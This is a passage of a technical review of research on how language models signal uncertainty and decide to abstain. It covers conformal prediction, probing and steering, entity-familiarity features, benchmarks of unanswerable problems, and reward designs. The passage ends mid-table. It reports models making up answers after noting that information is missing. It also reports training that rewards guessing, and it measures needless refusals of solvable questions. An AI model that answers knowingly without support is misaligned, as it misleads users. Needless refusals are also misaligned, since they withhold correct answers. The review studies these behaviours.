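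Even with a fixed zero point, LogTokU would measure evidence for tokens, which is narrower than evidence for an answer. In one medical reply, it rated a comma as a case where the model had evidence for several suitable tokens. That rating is reasonable for punctuation, but it gives little information about whether the medical claim is true.

### Answers not yet sampled

Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample. Suppose ten samples from a language model contain one answer four times, two answers twice each and two answers once each. The missing mass is the probability that the next sample will be an answer other than these five.

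The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

(number of answers seen exactly once) / (number of samples)

which is 2/10 = 0.20 in the example. The estimate works because an answer occurs exactly once when none of the other samples matches it. Each of the ten samples had the chance to be new relative to the other nine, and two were. The proportion of one-off answers is thus an estimate of how often a further sample brings something new.

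If all ten samples give the same answer, no answer occurs exactly once, so the estimate of the missing mass is 0/10 = 0. This may be nearly correct for the model, which would probably give the same answer again. But if that answer is wrong, the samples have certainly missed the right one. The missing mass equals the chance of having missed the right answer only if the model gives each answer as often as that answer is right.

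Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, make this assumption to derive their method, CPQ, but not to guarantee its results. CPQ returns a set of sampled answers, to which it may add the outcome "everything else". As in other conformal methods, a threshold set on questions with known answers guarantees the coverage. The scores are:

sampled answer: 1 − its estimated probability

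everything else: 2 − the estimated missing mass

The set includes every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold. Sampled answers score at most 1 and "everything else" scores at least 1, so CPQ includes "everything else" only when the sampled answers do not give enough coverage.

CPQ also uses the samples to determine when to stop sampling. It estimates how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass as 2 × (number of answers seen exactly twice) / (number of samples)². In the example, this estimate is 2 × 2/100 = 0.04, and CPQ would continue if its limit were lower than that. For ten identical answers, the estimate is 0, so CPQ would stop.

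Suppose the target is 90% coverage and the model repeats a single wrong answer for 6% of the calibration questions. The right answer to each of these questions belongs to "everything else", which scores 2 − 0 = 2. CPQ can leave these cases uncovered and still meet its target, so when the model makes the same kind of error on a new question, the set will contain only the wrong answer. If the share were 12%, the threshold would have to rise to 2, and every set would include "everything else", even for questions that the model answers correctly. CPQ meets its coverage target in both cases, but it never identifies which unanimous answers are wrong.

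CPQ makes sets more informative on average. On grade-school mathematics problems with a 95% target, 16% of its sets included "everything else", compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods that used the same average number of samples. On a task about dates with a 70% target, the figures were 25% for CPQ and 51% and 32% for the earlier methods. Noorani and colleagues had to add "everything else" as an outcome to the earlier methods, which were not designed for it.

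"Everything else" in a set of possible answers covers several situations that people might want to distinguish. If the question is who designed a town's bridge, the designer could be someone the model would name on the fortieth attempt or someone it has never encountered. The town could also have no bridge, in which case no further answer would help, but the set would look the same.

### Whether a right answer is within reach

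Sadeghi and Becker (2026) test for one of these situations directly in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They gave 4,000 questions from PopQA to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions cover facts such as a film's director or a person's birthplace, for both popular and obscure subjects. Each model answered each question six times, once by choosing the most probable token at every step and five times by random sampling. The models could also reply "I don't know", and did so for 57% to 78% of the questions.

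Sadeghi and Becker count a right answer as within reach if at least one of the six answers is correct. They call a wrong first answer an uncertain error if none of the six is correct and at most two of the five samples repeat it. They call it a confident error if at least four samples repeat it. A confident error is therefore similar to five identical wrong answers, which have a semantic entropy of 0.

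A probe trained on the activations just before the model answers predicted whether none of the six answers would be right, with an AUROC of 0.915 for Llama, 0.945 for Qwen and 0.933 for Gemma. On questions that the model had not initially answered correctly, with abstentions included, the probe was better in all three models than the entropy of the first answer token's probabilities at predicting whether the model could reach a right answer. But entropy was better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones.

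We would expect roughly this pattern if the two signals measure different things. Answers vary from sample to sample when the model's probability is spread out, and entropy measures that spread. Whether one of the answers is right depends on something else, and the activations contain more information about it.

However, the AUROCs make the evidence look stronger than it is. The models abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions with no right answer, so a probe could do well largely by predicting when the model would say "I don't know". Among wrong answers alone, the probe clearly beat entropy only in Llama and Gemma. There were also few cases to test, because only 33 to 71 wrong first answers per model had a right answer among the samples.

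Five samples are also too few to show that a model cannot produce the right answer. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, all five samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 0.77 when p is 0.05 and 0.44 when p is 0.15.

### Steering toward "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker then tried to make the models abstain more often. They took a direction pointing from questions with a right answer among the six to questions without one, similar to the unanswerability direction for passages, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered. To compare different directions fairly, they scaled each one to change the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The table shows the increase in abstentions, in percentage points, with the number of questions in parentheses.

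| First answer and direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 (180) | +30 (123) | +18 (328) |
| Confident error | +5 (259) | +4 (83) | +2 (576) |
| Right answer | +7 (845) | +3 (472) | +1 (644) |
| Uncertain error, random direction | +7 (180) | +9 (123) | +1 (328) |

Steering mostly removed errors that sampling would already have exposed. It made Llama withhold about 80 uncertain errors and 13 confident ones, but also 63 right answers. The tradeoff was better in Gemma, which withheld about 60 uncertain errors and 12 confident ones, but only 5 right answers.

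The push rarely produced the right answer. When the first answer was wrong but a right one was within reach, the push corrected 11% of answers in Llama and 3% in each of the other models. A push in a random direction corrected 6% to 9%. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the push changed which of several nearly tied answers the model gave, but didn't help it retrieve the fact.

Applying the direction only to questions that the probe flagged reduced the number of right answers lost to abstention. In Qwen, this kept 84% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and 29% of those on right answers. In Llama, it kept 65% and 33%. Choosing the questions by first-token entropy instead worked better in Llama, where it kept 90% and 46%, but not in Qwen.

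A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions that a model answered correctly every time when asked directly, then reworded the prompts until it gave a wrong answer. Some of these wrong answers had high certainty. Steering towards accuracy reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had answered correctly every time when asked directly, and by less than 8% where it had not. Simhi and colleagues take the difference as support for their classification, since steering cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. This is reasonable support, although the PopQA study's random directions show that steering in almost any direction removes a few errors.

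A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty whether or not it has learned the right one. If it has, another prompt may be enough to correct the error, but not otherwise.

### Features for known and unknown names

A model might detect that it lacks an answer partly by detecting that the subject of the question is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for a signal of this unfamiliarity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction is called a latent, and many have a recognizable meaning.

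Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. At the last token of each name, they calculated for every latent:

separation = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

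To find a latent that signals unknown entities in general, the researchers took each latent's lowest separation across the four entity types and chose the latent for which this was highest. They found a latent for known entities in the same way, with the two shares reversed. The known-entity latent responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The latents that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

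They then changed the latents in the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as one about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, when it would otherwise have declined to answer. When they altered the weights so that the model could not write to the unknown-entity direction, it declined much less often. The unknown-entity direction also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which normally use that attention to retrieve facts about the entity. Anthropic researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known entities suppress a default refusal.

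Ferrando and colleagues had to push hard to get these results. They added a vector about twice as long as the activations themselves. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the latents have the same effect at values that occur naturally. They paired each question about an unknown entity with a similar one about a known entity and copied the latent's value from the first to the second. The measure is

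strength = (increase in abstention after copying) / (natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question)

For example, suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 80% of questions about unknown ones. If copying the value raises the 10% rate to 17%, the strength is 7/70 = 0.1, so the latent reproduces a tenth of the natural difference.

Che and Li confirmed that both latents separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering with the unknown-entity latent causes abstention. But setting either latent to natural values reproduced only a small part of the difference. A separate direction for refusing instructions had an effect at natural values, so the test could detect such an effect.

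They also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its "unknown" value into questions about known entities had a strong effect, but copying its "known" value into questions about unknown entities had a weak one. In Gemma 2 2B, the first effect was weak and the second was strong. A direction can therefore be enough to produce abstention in one model without being necessary for it, and the same method can find a direction with a different role in another model.

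This matters more for steering than for simply detecting unfamiliar names. A push far outside the natural range may work through a mechanism the model does not normally use, whereas an indicator can be accurate even if the model does not use it.

Recognizing a name and deciding to abstain also seem partly separate. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Gemma-4-12B, found that the model declined to answer questions about 24% of known athletes and 81% of real but unknown ones. Steering along a familiarity direction could raise the refusal rate for known athletes to 100% or lower the rate for unknown ones to 0. Among known athletes, refusals were concentrated on the less familiar ones, but among unknown and invented athletes, familiarity did not predict which questions the model would decline. Steering along a different direction in a later layer lowered the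 refusal rate for unknown athletes from 81% to 40% without changing their familiarity.

These signals don't test whether an answer exists. An obscure player and an invented one can both be unfamiliar to a model, although only the obscure player has a birthplace. A model may also answer many questions about a town correctly but be unable to name the designer of its bridge, either because it never learned the name or because the town has no bridge.

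### Questions about things that do not exist

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, come closer to testing uncertainty about whether an answer exists. They wrote 100 factual questions with verifiable answers and 100 unanswerable questions about nonexistent people, fictional diseases, future events and invented citations. They put all 200 to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A model succeeded if it answered the first kind correctly and declined to answer the second.

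The entropy of the token probabilities, averaged over the reply, identified failures with an AUROC of 0.757. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, because it tended to be higher when they were inventing something. Without any checking, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable. Checking the 20% whose entropy most strongly suggested failure raised this to 86.7%, compared with 82.8% when length was used to choose which replies to check. Checking a random 20% would have raised it to at most 80.6%.

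Entropy failed as a way to detect invented citations, which had lower entropy than real ones. This is probably because a model can easily produce a plausible name and year, while a real reference requires particular details. Mason and Anand improved their results slightly by looking up citations in a database instead.

They also give a theoretical reason why some errors are unavoidable. For example, a model might be asked what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study may or may not exist, but a model given only the question must assign the same probabilities to its replies in both cases. To answer correctly at least 90% of the time if the study exists and abstain at least 90% of the time if it doesn't, the model would need probabilities that add up to at least 1.8, which is impossible because they can't total more than 1.

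The proof assumes the same model in both worlds, which limits its scope. A model trained in the world where the study exists might have read it, and would then behave differently from one trained in the world where it doesn't. The proof applies when the study is too obscure to have affected the model's training. In that case, the best possible reply depends on how often questions of this kind refer to real studies, and a search would be more useful than any confidence score.

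Invented people and diseases have unfamiliar names, so entropy in this experiment could have detected unfamiliarity rather than the absence of an answer. To distinguish between these explanations, the test would need many real but obscure subjects among the answerable questions.

Wording is another confound, as it was in Wagner's tests on SelfAware. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that word frequencies alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94 on both the SelfAware and KUQ benchmarks. Both take their answerable questions from existing quiz datasets and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere. After the researchers removed the part of the activations that word frequencies could predict, the rest still separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. The researchers still consider it unresolved whether models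 represent such unanswerable questions separately from other kinds.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) tests refusals with UnknownBench, which offers a more useful contrast. One part contains questions about concepts with made-up names, and another contains ordinary questions with nouns replaced by such concepts. A model could do well on both by detecting unfamiliar words. The third part, FalseQA, contains questions about relations that do not hold between the things named. Those things can all be familiar, so a model has to detect that the premise is false.

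## Reasoning models given problems that cannot be solved

A mathematics problem with a missing condition may contain nothing unusual, whereas a question about an invented disease at least contains an unfamiliar name. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the problem leaves out the price of the first 16 minutes.

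If the opening price is r dollars a minute, the cost in dollars is

16 × r + 20 × 0.20 = 16r + 4

An opening price of 25 cents gives a cost of $8.00, and 30 cents gives $8.80. Since the price drops to 20 cents, r must be above 0.20 and the cost above $7.20, but the text doesn't narrow either down further. To notice that the opening price is missing, a solver has to work out which quantities the answer depends on and check that the text includes each of them.

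*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a question answerable if the information supplied supports exactly one answer. The payphone problem supports many answers, and a problem with contradictory conditions supports none.

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before giving a final answer, often find such gaps. But Li and Gu report that when the reasoning model Qwen3-4B explicitly notes that a condition is missing, it still makes up an answer more than 40% of the time.

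### AbstentionBench

The best-known evidence on reasoning and abstention comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They combined 20 datasets into a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions and tested 20 models. Their six categories of question differ in whether a right answer exists:

| Category | Trouble with the question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | It assumes something untrue | None |
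| Answer unknown | Nobody has established an agreed answer | None that anyone can give |
| Underspecified context | The text lacks a needed detail | One, if someone supplies the detail |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | A different one for each reading |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | A different one for each viewpoint |
| Stale | The facts may have changed since training | One, but the model may have learned an older one |

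The payphone problem has an underspecified context. So does a question about how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram and the question doesn't give the dog's weight.

The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A caveat or a remark that part of the question has no answer counts as abstaining. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

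Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. More accurate models abstained more on school mathematics with the context removed, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training. The second result makes sense, because nothing in these questions shows that the answer has changed, and a model that learned the old answer well is more likely to give it.

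To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. The average covers only two pairs of models. Longer reasoning had a less consistent effect. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention fell on one set of mathematics problems and did not improve on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

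### Whether the finding still holds

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of open models of about 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. Even so, the reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while the opposite was true of the ordinary models.

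The reasoning models usually identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, but they kept going and wrote at least as much for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. In a separate experiment, 83 people spent about the same time on both kinds of question, and they were more accurate at judging answerability than the reasoning models were at abstaining. The people had an easier task, though, because they saw examples first and chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable".

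Most of those models date from 2025. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a closed model released in 2026, on flawed instructions for robots and found that it abstained less often at higher levels of reasoning effort. This extends Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about how long a model reasons, which was less consistent than their finding about how developers trained it. The loss from reasoning training still holds for open models of moderate size, but none of these studies settles whether it holds for the strongest closed models of late 2026.

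### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, argue that reasoning models recognize unsolvable problems internally but fail to act on it. One of their examples defines an operation ⊗ on nonzero numbers by a ⊗ b = a²/b and asks for

[(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)]

With the definition, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 3/4, so the answer is −2/3. Without it, the problem has no definite answer. In the paper's example of a failure, a model assumes that ⊗ means addition and answers 6 − 6 = 0. Multiplication, or any other operation for which the grouping does not matter, would also give 0. A model could therefore make different assumptions in different samples and still give the same answer.

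Liu and colleagues gave 1,000 unsolvable problems to five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The problems lacked key information, contained vague or unrealistic conditions, referred to unrelated objects or omitted the question. The models correctly abstained on 18% to 52% of the problems and made up answers for 17% to 29%. On the remaining 31% to 54%, they were still reasoning when they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

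The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an answer. The models correctly abstained at one or more of these points on 19% to 47% of the problems for which they had made up an answer, and on 53% to 85% of those for which they had run out of tokens. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models gave a correct explanation at some point for 81% to 99% of the problems. The researchers also trained probes to tell solvable from unsolvable problems, and most of these were more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning.

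These tests show that the models could often identify the flaw, but not that they had already done so. Asking a model why a problem is unanswerable tells it that the problem is unanswerable. A problem also counts as recognized if the model abstains after just one of many interruptions. Averaged over all interruptions, the abstention rate was only 6% to 37% for problems with made-up answers. The late probes may also detect text the model has already written, such as a remark that ⊗ is undefined.

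Gu and colleagues measured recognition more directly by having another model check whether the written reasoning mentioned the gap. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the result separates into two factors:

P(abstains) = P(notices) × P(abstains, given that it notices)

0.21 = 0.53 × 0.40

Out of 100 unanswerable questions, the model abstained on about 21, answered 32 despite noting a gap, and answered 47 without mentioning one. "Erring knowingly" therefore describes a large share of its failures, but not most. Some of the 47 could also be knowing errors, since a model might detect a gap without writing about it.

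Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, looked for this unwritten recognition. They trained probes on models' activations to predict whether a problem was solvable, then compared the predictions with the models' written verdicts. For unsolvable problems in English, the two agreed 27% of the time for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026. When the prompt allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable, agreement rose to 76%. Much of the gap between what the activations contain and what the model writes may therefore depend on whether it treats "unsolvable" as a permitted reply. However, the researchers trained the probes on the true labels, so a probe's prediction is only indirect evidence of what the model has concluded.

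Liu and colleagues' remedy uses a probe while the model reasons. When the probe's estimate that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction not to guess or assume anything and to reply "I don't know" if information is missing. It then ends the reasoning. The table gives percentages for 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems.

| Model | Abstained, before | Abstained, after | Abstained with the right reason, after | Solvable problems right, before | Solvable problems right, after |
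|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 69.0 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

The gains are large, and the losses on solvable problems are small. The instruction is essential. In the three models tested without it, ending the reasoning early increased the share of made-up answers, from 16.6% to 30.3% in Qwen3-8B. A model forced to stop must still output something, and by default it outputs a number.

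### Blaming the question or the model

Between 8 and 12 percentage points of the abstentions in the table came with a wrong reason or no reason. The reason matters because it determines what the system should do next. If the payphone problem lacks a price, the system should ask for it. If the problem is complete but too hard, the system should use a calculator, a search or a larger model.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions. A model must answer, reply "data uncertain" if the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or reply "model uncertain" if the question has an answer that the model can't produce. "Model uncertain" is correct whenever a model fails to answer an answerable question, so the correct label for the same question can differ between models.

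Ren and colleagues tested 18 models and gave each an F1 score for each label, which combines how many of the right cases the model finds with how often its label is right. These are some of the results for mathematics, in percent:

| Model | Right answers | F1, data uncertain | F1, model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 52.4 | 76.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 80.4 | 62.8 | 35.0 |
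| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |

A score of 0.0 means the thinking version of Qwen3-235B never correctly attributed a failure to its own limits. Thinking lowered the average of the two F1 scores in all five pairs of Qwen3 models. Some of this drop could be a selection effect, since a model that solves more problems leaves a harder set of failures to classify, but that can't explain much of the drop in Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy barely changed. Thinking lowered the average most in the subject where reasoning training is most intensive, while on questions of knowledge it raised the average in four of the five pairs.

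The scores for "data uncertain" look better than they are. A system that gave every question this label would find all the unanswerable ones, and half of its labels would be right, because the benchmark weights unanswerable questions equally with answerable ones the model failed. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. On the knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B without thinking scored 69.8% for this label and 4.0% for the other label, close to what it would score by answering "data uncertain" every time. The unanswerable knowledge questions also come from SelfAware, where a question's wording alone is a strong clue to whether it can be answered.

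Models mistook a problem's missing information for their own inability to solve it, and they also made the opposite error. One problem says that Marissa makes three-quarters as many pounds of chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two hours, and asks how much they make together in 12 hours. If Ruiz makes x pounds in two hours, the total is 6x + 9x = 15x, and nothing in the problem determines x. Models often introduced a symbol like x and then blamed their own inability to find its value. When asked which joke an editor had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a particular leap day, they often called the question vague, though it has a definite answer.

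Attributing the difficulty to the question seems to be more common. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, asked six models whether a difficulty came from missing documents, an ambiguous question or limited ability. The best model was right 55% of the time. Llama 3 70B was right 41% of the time, barely better than the 38% it would have scored by always answering "ambiguous". It recognized 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 2% of the cases beyond its ability. In one example, a model received a clear request for yoga classes in New York along with documents about London, and asked whether the user meant London.

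They instead have the model write a follow-up question about whatever confuses it. If the follow-up has one factual answer, the system searches for documents. If several answers would fit, it asks the user. If the follow-up just repeats the original question, the system tries longer reasoning.

The way a model's answers disagree can also indicate why the model is uncertain. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held the office until July and Arthur Meighen afterwards, so a model that knows both facts may give either name. The paper's method samples ten answers to each question, keeps the questions with high disagreement, and has a second model label each one as ambiguous, as showing a gap in knowledge, or as both.

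To check the labels, they clarified each question and sampled answers again. If the original question was ambiguous, asking about December 1920 should make the model answer "Meighen" every time, but it shouldn't help a model that doesn't know who held the office. The table shows how much the entropy of Llama 3 8B's answers fell.

| Label | AmbigQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 37% | 67% |
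| Both | 28% | 54% |
| Gap in knowledge | 24% | 52% |

The order matches the prediction on both datasets, but the differences are too small to diagnose an individual question. A fall of 50% on OpenBookQA would not be unusual under any of the three labels. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that this check cannot measure precisely how often the labels are right. The method also examines only questions on which the model's answers disagree, so it would skip the payphone problem if the model assumed 25 cents every time.

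### Why grading can reward guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. If a wrong answer instead costs λ points, Chow's rule applies. Abstaining forgoes 1 of the 1 + λ points between a right and a wrong answer, so the penalty for declining is c = 1/(1 + λ), and the model should answer only when p > 1 − c = λ/(1 + λ):

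| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

Reinforcement learning can train a model to guess habitually when the reward favors guessing. In the common method GRPO, which Tsvilodub and colleagues describe, the model writes a group of replies to the same problem. Training then makes each reply more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that among eight replies to a hard problem, one is a lucky guess, four are wrong and three are abstentions. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other reply earns 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess has an advantage of about 2.65. The wrong answers and the abstentions each have an advantage of about −0.38, so training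 discourages both equally.

If a problem is unsolvable and the grader rejects every reply, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. More often, the training data contains no such problems. The model then sees only problems that have answers, and learns to assume that every problem has one.

Two experiments support this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of the Tülu 3 models and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ordinary rewards only on answerable mathematics problems. The model's accuracy in mathematics barely changed, from 72.3% to 72.7%, but its F1 for recognizing incomplete problems fell from 68.6% to 21.4%. Grading is probably not the only cause, because the Tülu models had already become much worse at handling missing context in an earlier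 stage, when they learned to imitate example replies.

A penalty for errors teaches a model when to abstain, but not which reason to give. "The opening price is missing" and "this is too hard for me" both earn 0, so training has no preference between them. Ren and colleagues therefore give 1 point for a right answer or the right label, 0 for an unsuccessful "model uncertain", and −1 for anything else. Some of their training problems are deliberately too hard, and for those "model uncertain" is the right label. Leaving these aside, here are the expected rewards for two problems on which the model has only a 10% chance of giving an accepted answer:

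| Probability that information is missing | Answer | "Data uncertain" | "Model uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |

With this reward, the best reply also depends on whether the problem is complete, whereas a plain penalty of 1 would lead to the same abstention in both rows. In mathematics, the training raised the thinking version of Qwen3-8B's F1 for "model uncertain" from 18.7% to 60.8% and for "data uncertain" from 47.4% to 66.2%, without reducing accuracy. Both scores also rose on knowledge questions, although all the training problems were mathematical.

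### The cost of teaching models to abstain

Other methods reward abstention on unsolvable problems without distinguishing whether the difficulty comes from the problem or the model. Gu and colleagues train a model to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it judges the question unanswerable. The main part of their reward is 1 for abstaining on an incomplete question or solving a complete one, −1 for abstaining on a complete one, and 0 for any other answer.

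Let q be the probability that the question is incomplete and s the chance that the model would solve it if it were complete. Abstaining has an expected reward of q − (1 − q), and answering has one of (1 − q) × s. Abstaining is better when

q > (1 + s) / (2 + s)

The threshold is 2/3 for a problem the model would certainly solve and 1/2 for one it could never solve. If a problem is certainly complete, the model should always answer, even with a 5% chance of being right. This reward therefore teaches a model to recognize incomplete problems while encouraging it to guess at hard ones.

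Tsvilodub and colleagues reward the model for stopping soon after it notices a gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and the k-th is the first to mention missing information, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

A model that detects the gap in sentence 5 and correctly abstains after 20 sentences scores 0.625, but it would score 0.917 if it stopped after sentence 6. Across four models, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points on average in the main results, and accuracy on answerable ones fell by about 3 points. A simple length penalty reduced accuracy by about 9 points, probably because it also discourages reasoning that solvable problems need.

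Without using rewards or labels, Li and Gu train a model to behave as it would if the prompt told it to answer answerable questions and abstain on the others. Ten rounds of training on the payphone problem alone changed the model's behavior in mathematics, history and science. Training on a version with the missing price restored did not improve abstention, so the missing condition was essential. The payphone problem may have been a lucky choice. Training Qwen3-4B on each of six other unanswerable problems gave an overall accuracy of 67% to 84%, compared with 87% for the payphone problem and 67% with no training.

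The table compares the benefits and costs, in percent. Needless refusals are abstentions on solvable questions.

| Study, model and method | Abstained on unsolvable questions, before | After | Solvable questions right, before | After | Needless refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gu, Qwen3-8B, instruction only | 47.8 | 78.7 | 92.1 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Li and Gu, Qwen3-8B, one training example | 47.8 | 85.9 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 2.6 |
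| Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B, main reward only | 21.1 | 63.6 | 97.5 | 96.1 | 1.0 |
| Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B, judging first | 21.1 | 72.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 5.3 |
| Gu and colleagues, DeepSeek-14B, main reward only | 18.6 | 52.7 | 91.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| Gu and colleagues, DeepSeek-14B, judging first | 18.6 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 86.8 | 7.6 |

An instruction in the prompt achieves much of the improvement with little downside, which suggests that the untrained models already had much of the necessary ability. Judging first whether a problem can be solved makes models act on the gaps they detect. Both of Gu and colleagues' models then abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they detected a gap, so nearly all the remaining failures came from gaps they had missed.

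Whether a few percent of needless refusals is acceptable depends on how common unsolvable questions are. Suppose a developer expects 50 unsolvable questions in every 1,000. For Qwen3-30B, judging first would prevent about 4 more unsupported answers than training on the main reward alone, but would lose about 26 right answers. If half the questions were unsolvable, it would prevent 44 more unsupported answers and lose about 14 right answers.

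## Picking the best of several drafts when all may be bad

When one attempt at a problem is unreliable, a system can have a language model write several drafts and a second model choose among them. If every draft is bad, the second model still chooses one, unless it can judge whether the best draft is good enough.

The usual method is best-of-N sampling. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the language model writes N responses y_1, …, y_N to a prompt x, and the system returns

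y* = the response y_i with the highest reward r(x, y_i)

The rewards come from a reward model, a network that scores responses. Generating more drafts raises the chance that at least one is good, and the language model needs no further training.

Often, every draft is bad. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which on average solves a MATH benchmark problem on 27% of attempts. Ten attempts include a right answer 61% of the time, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

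### Why rewards have no natural zero

Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns rewards into the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is a softmax over two candidates, with the rewards as logits, so adding a constant to both rewards changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. So a response that gets a reward of 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response that gets −1 on another.

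Suppose a shop's chatbot writes two drafts for each customer who asks how to return a broken kettle. For one customer, both drafts explain the policy correctly, but one is clearer. For another, both drafts invent a policy, but one is more polite.

| Pair | Reward of better draft | Reward of worse draft | Probability of preferring the better draft |
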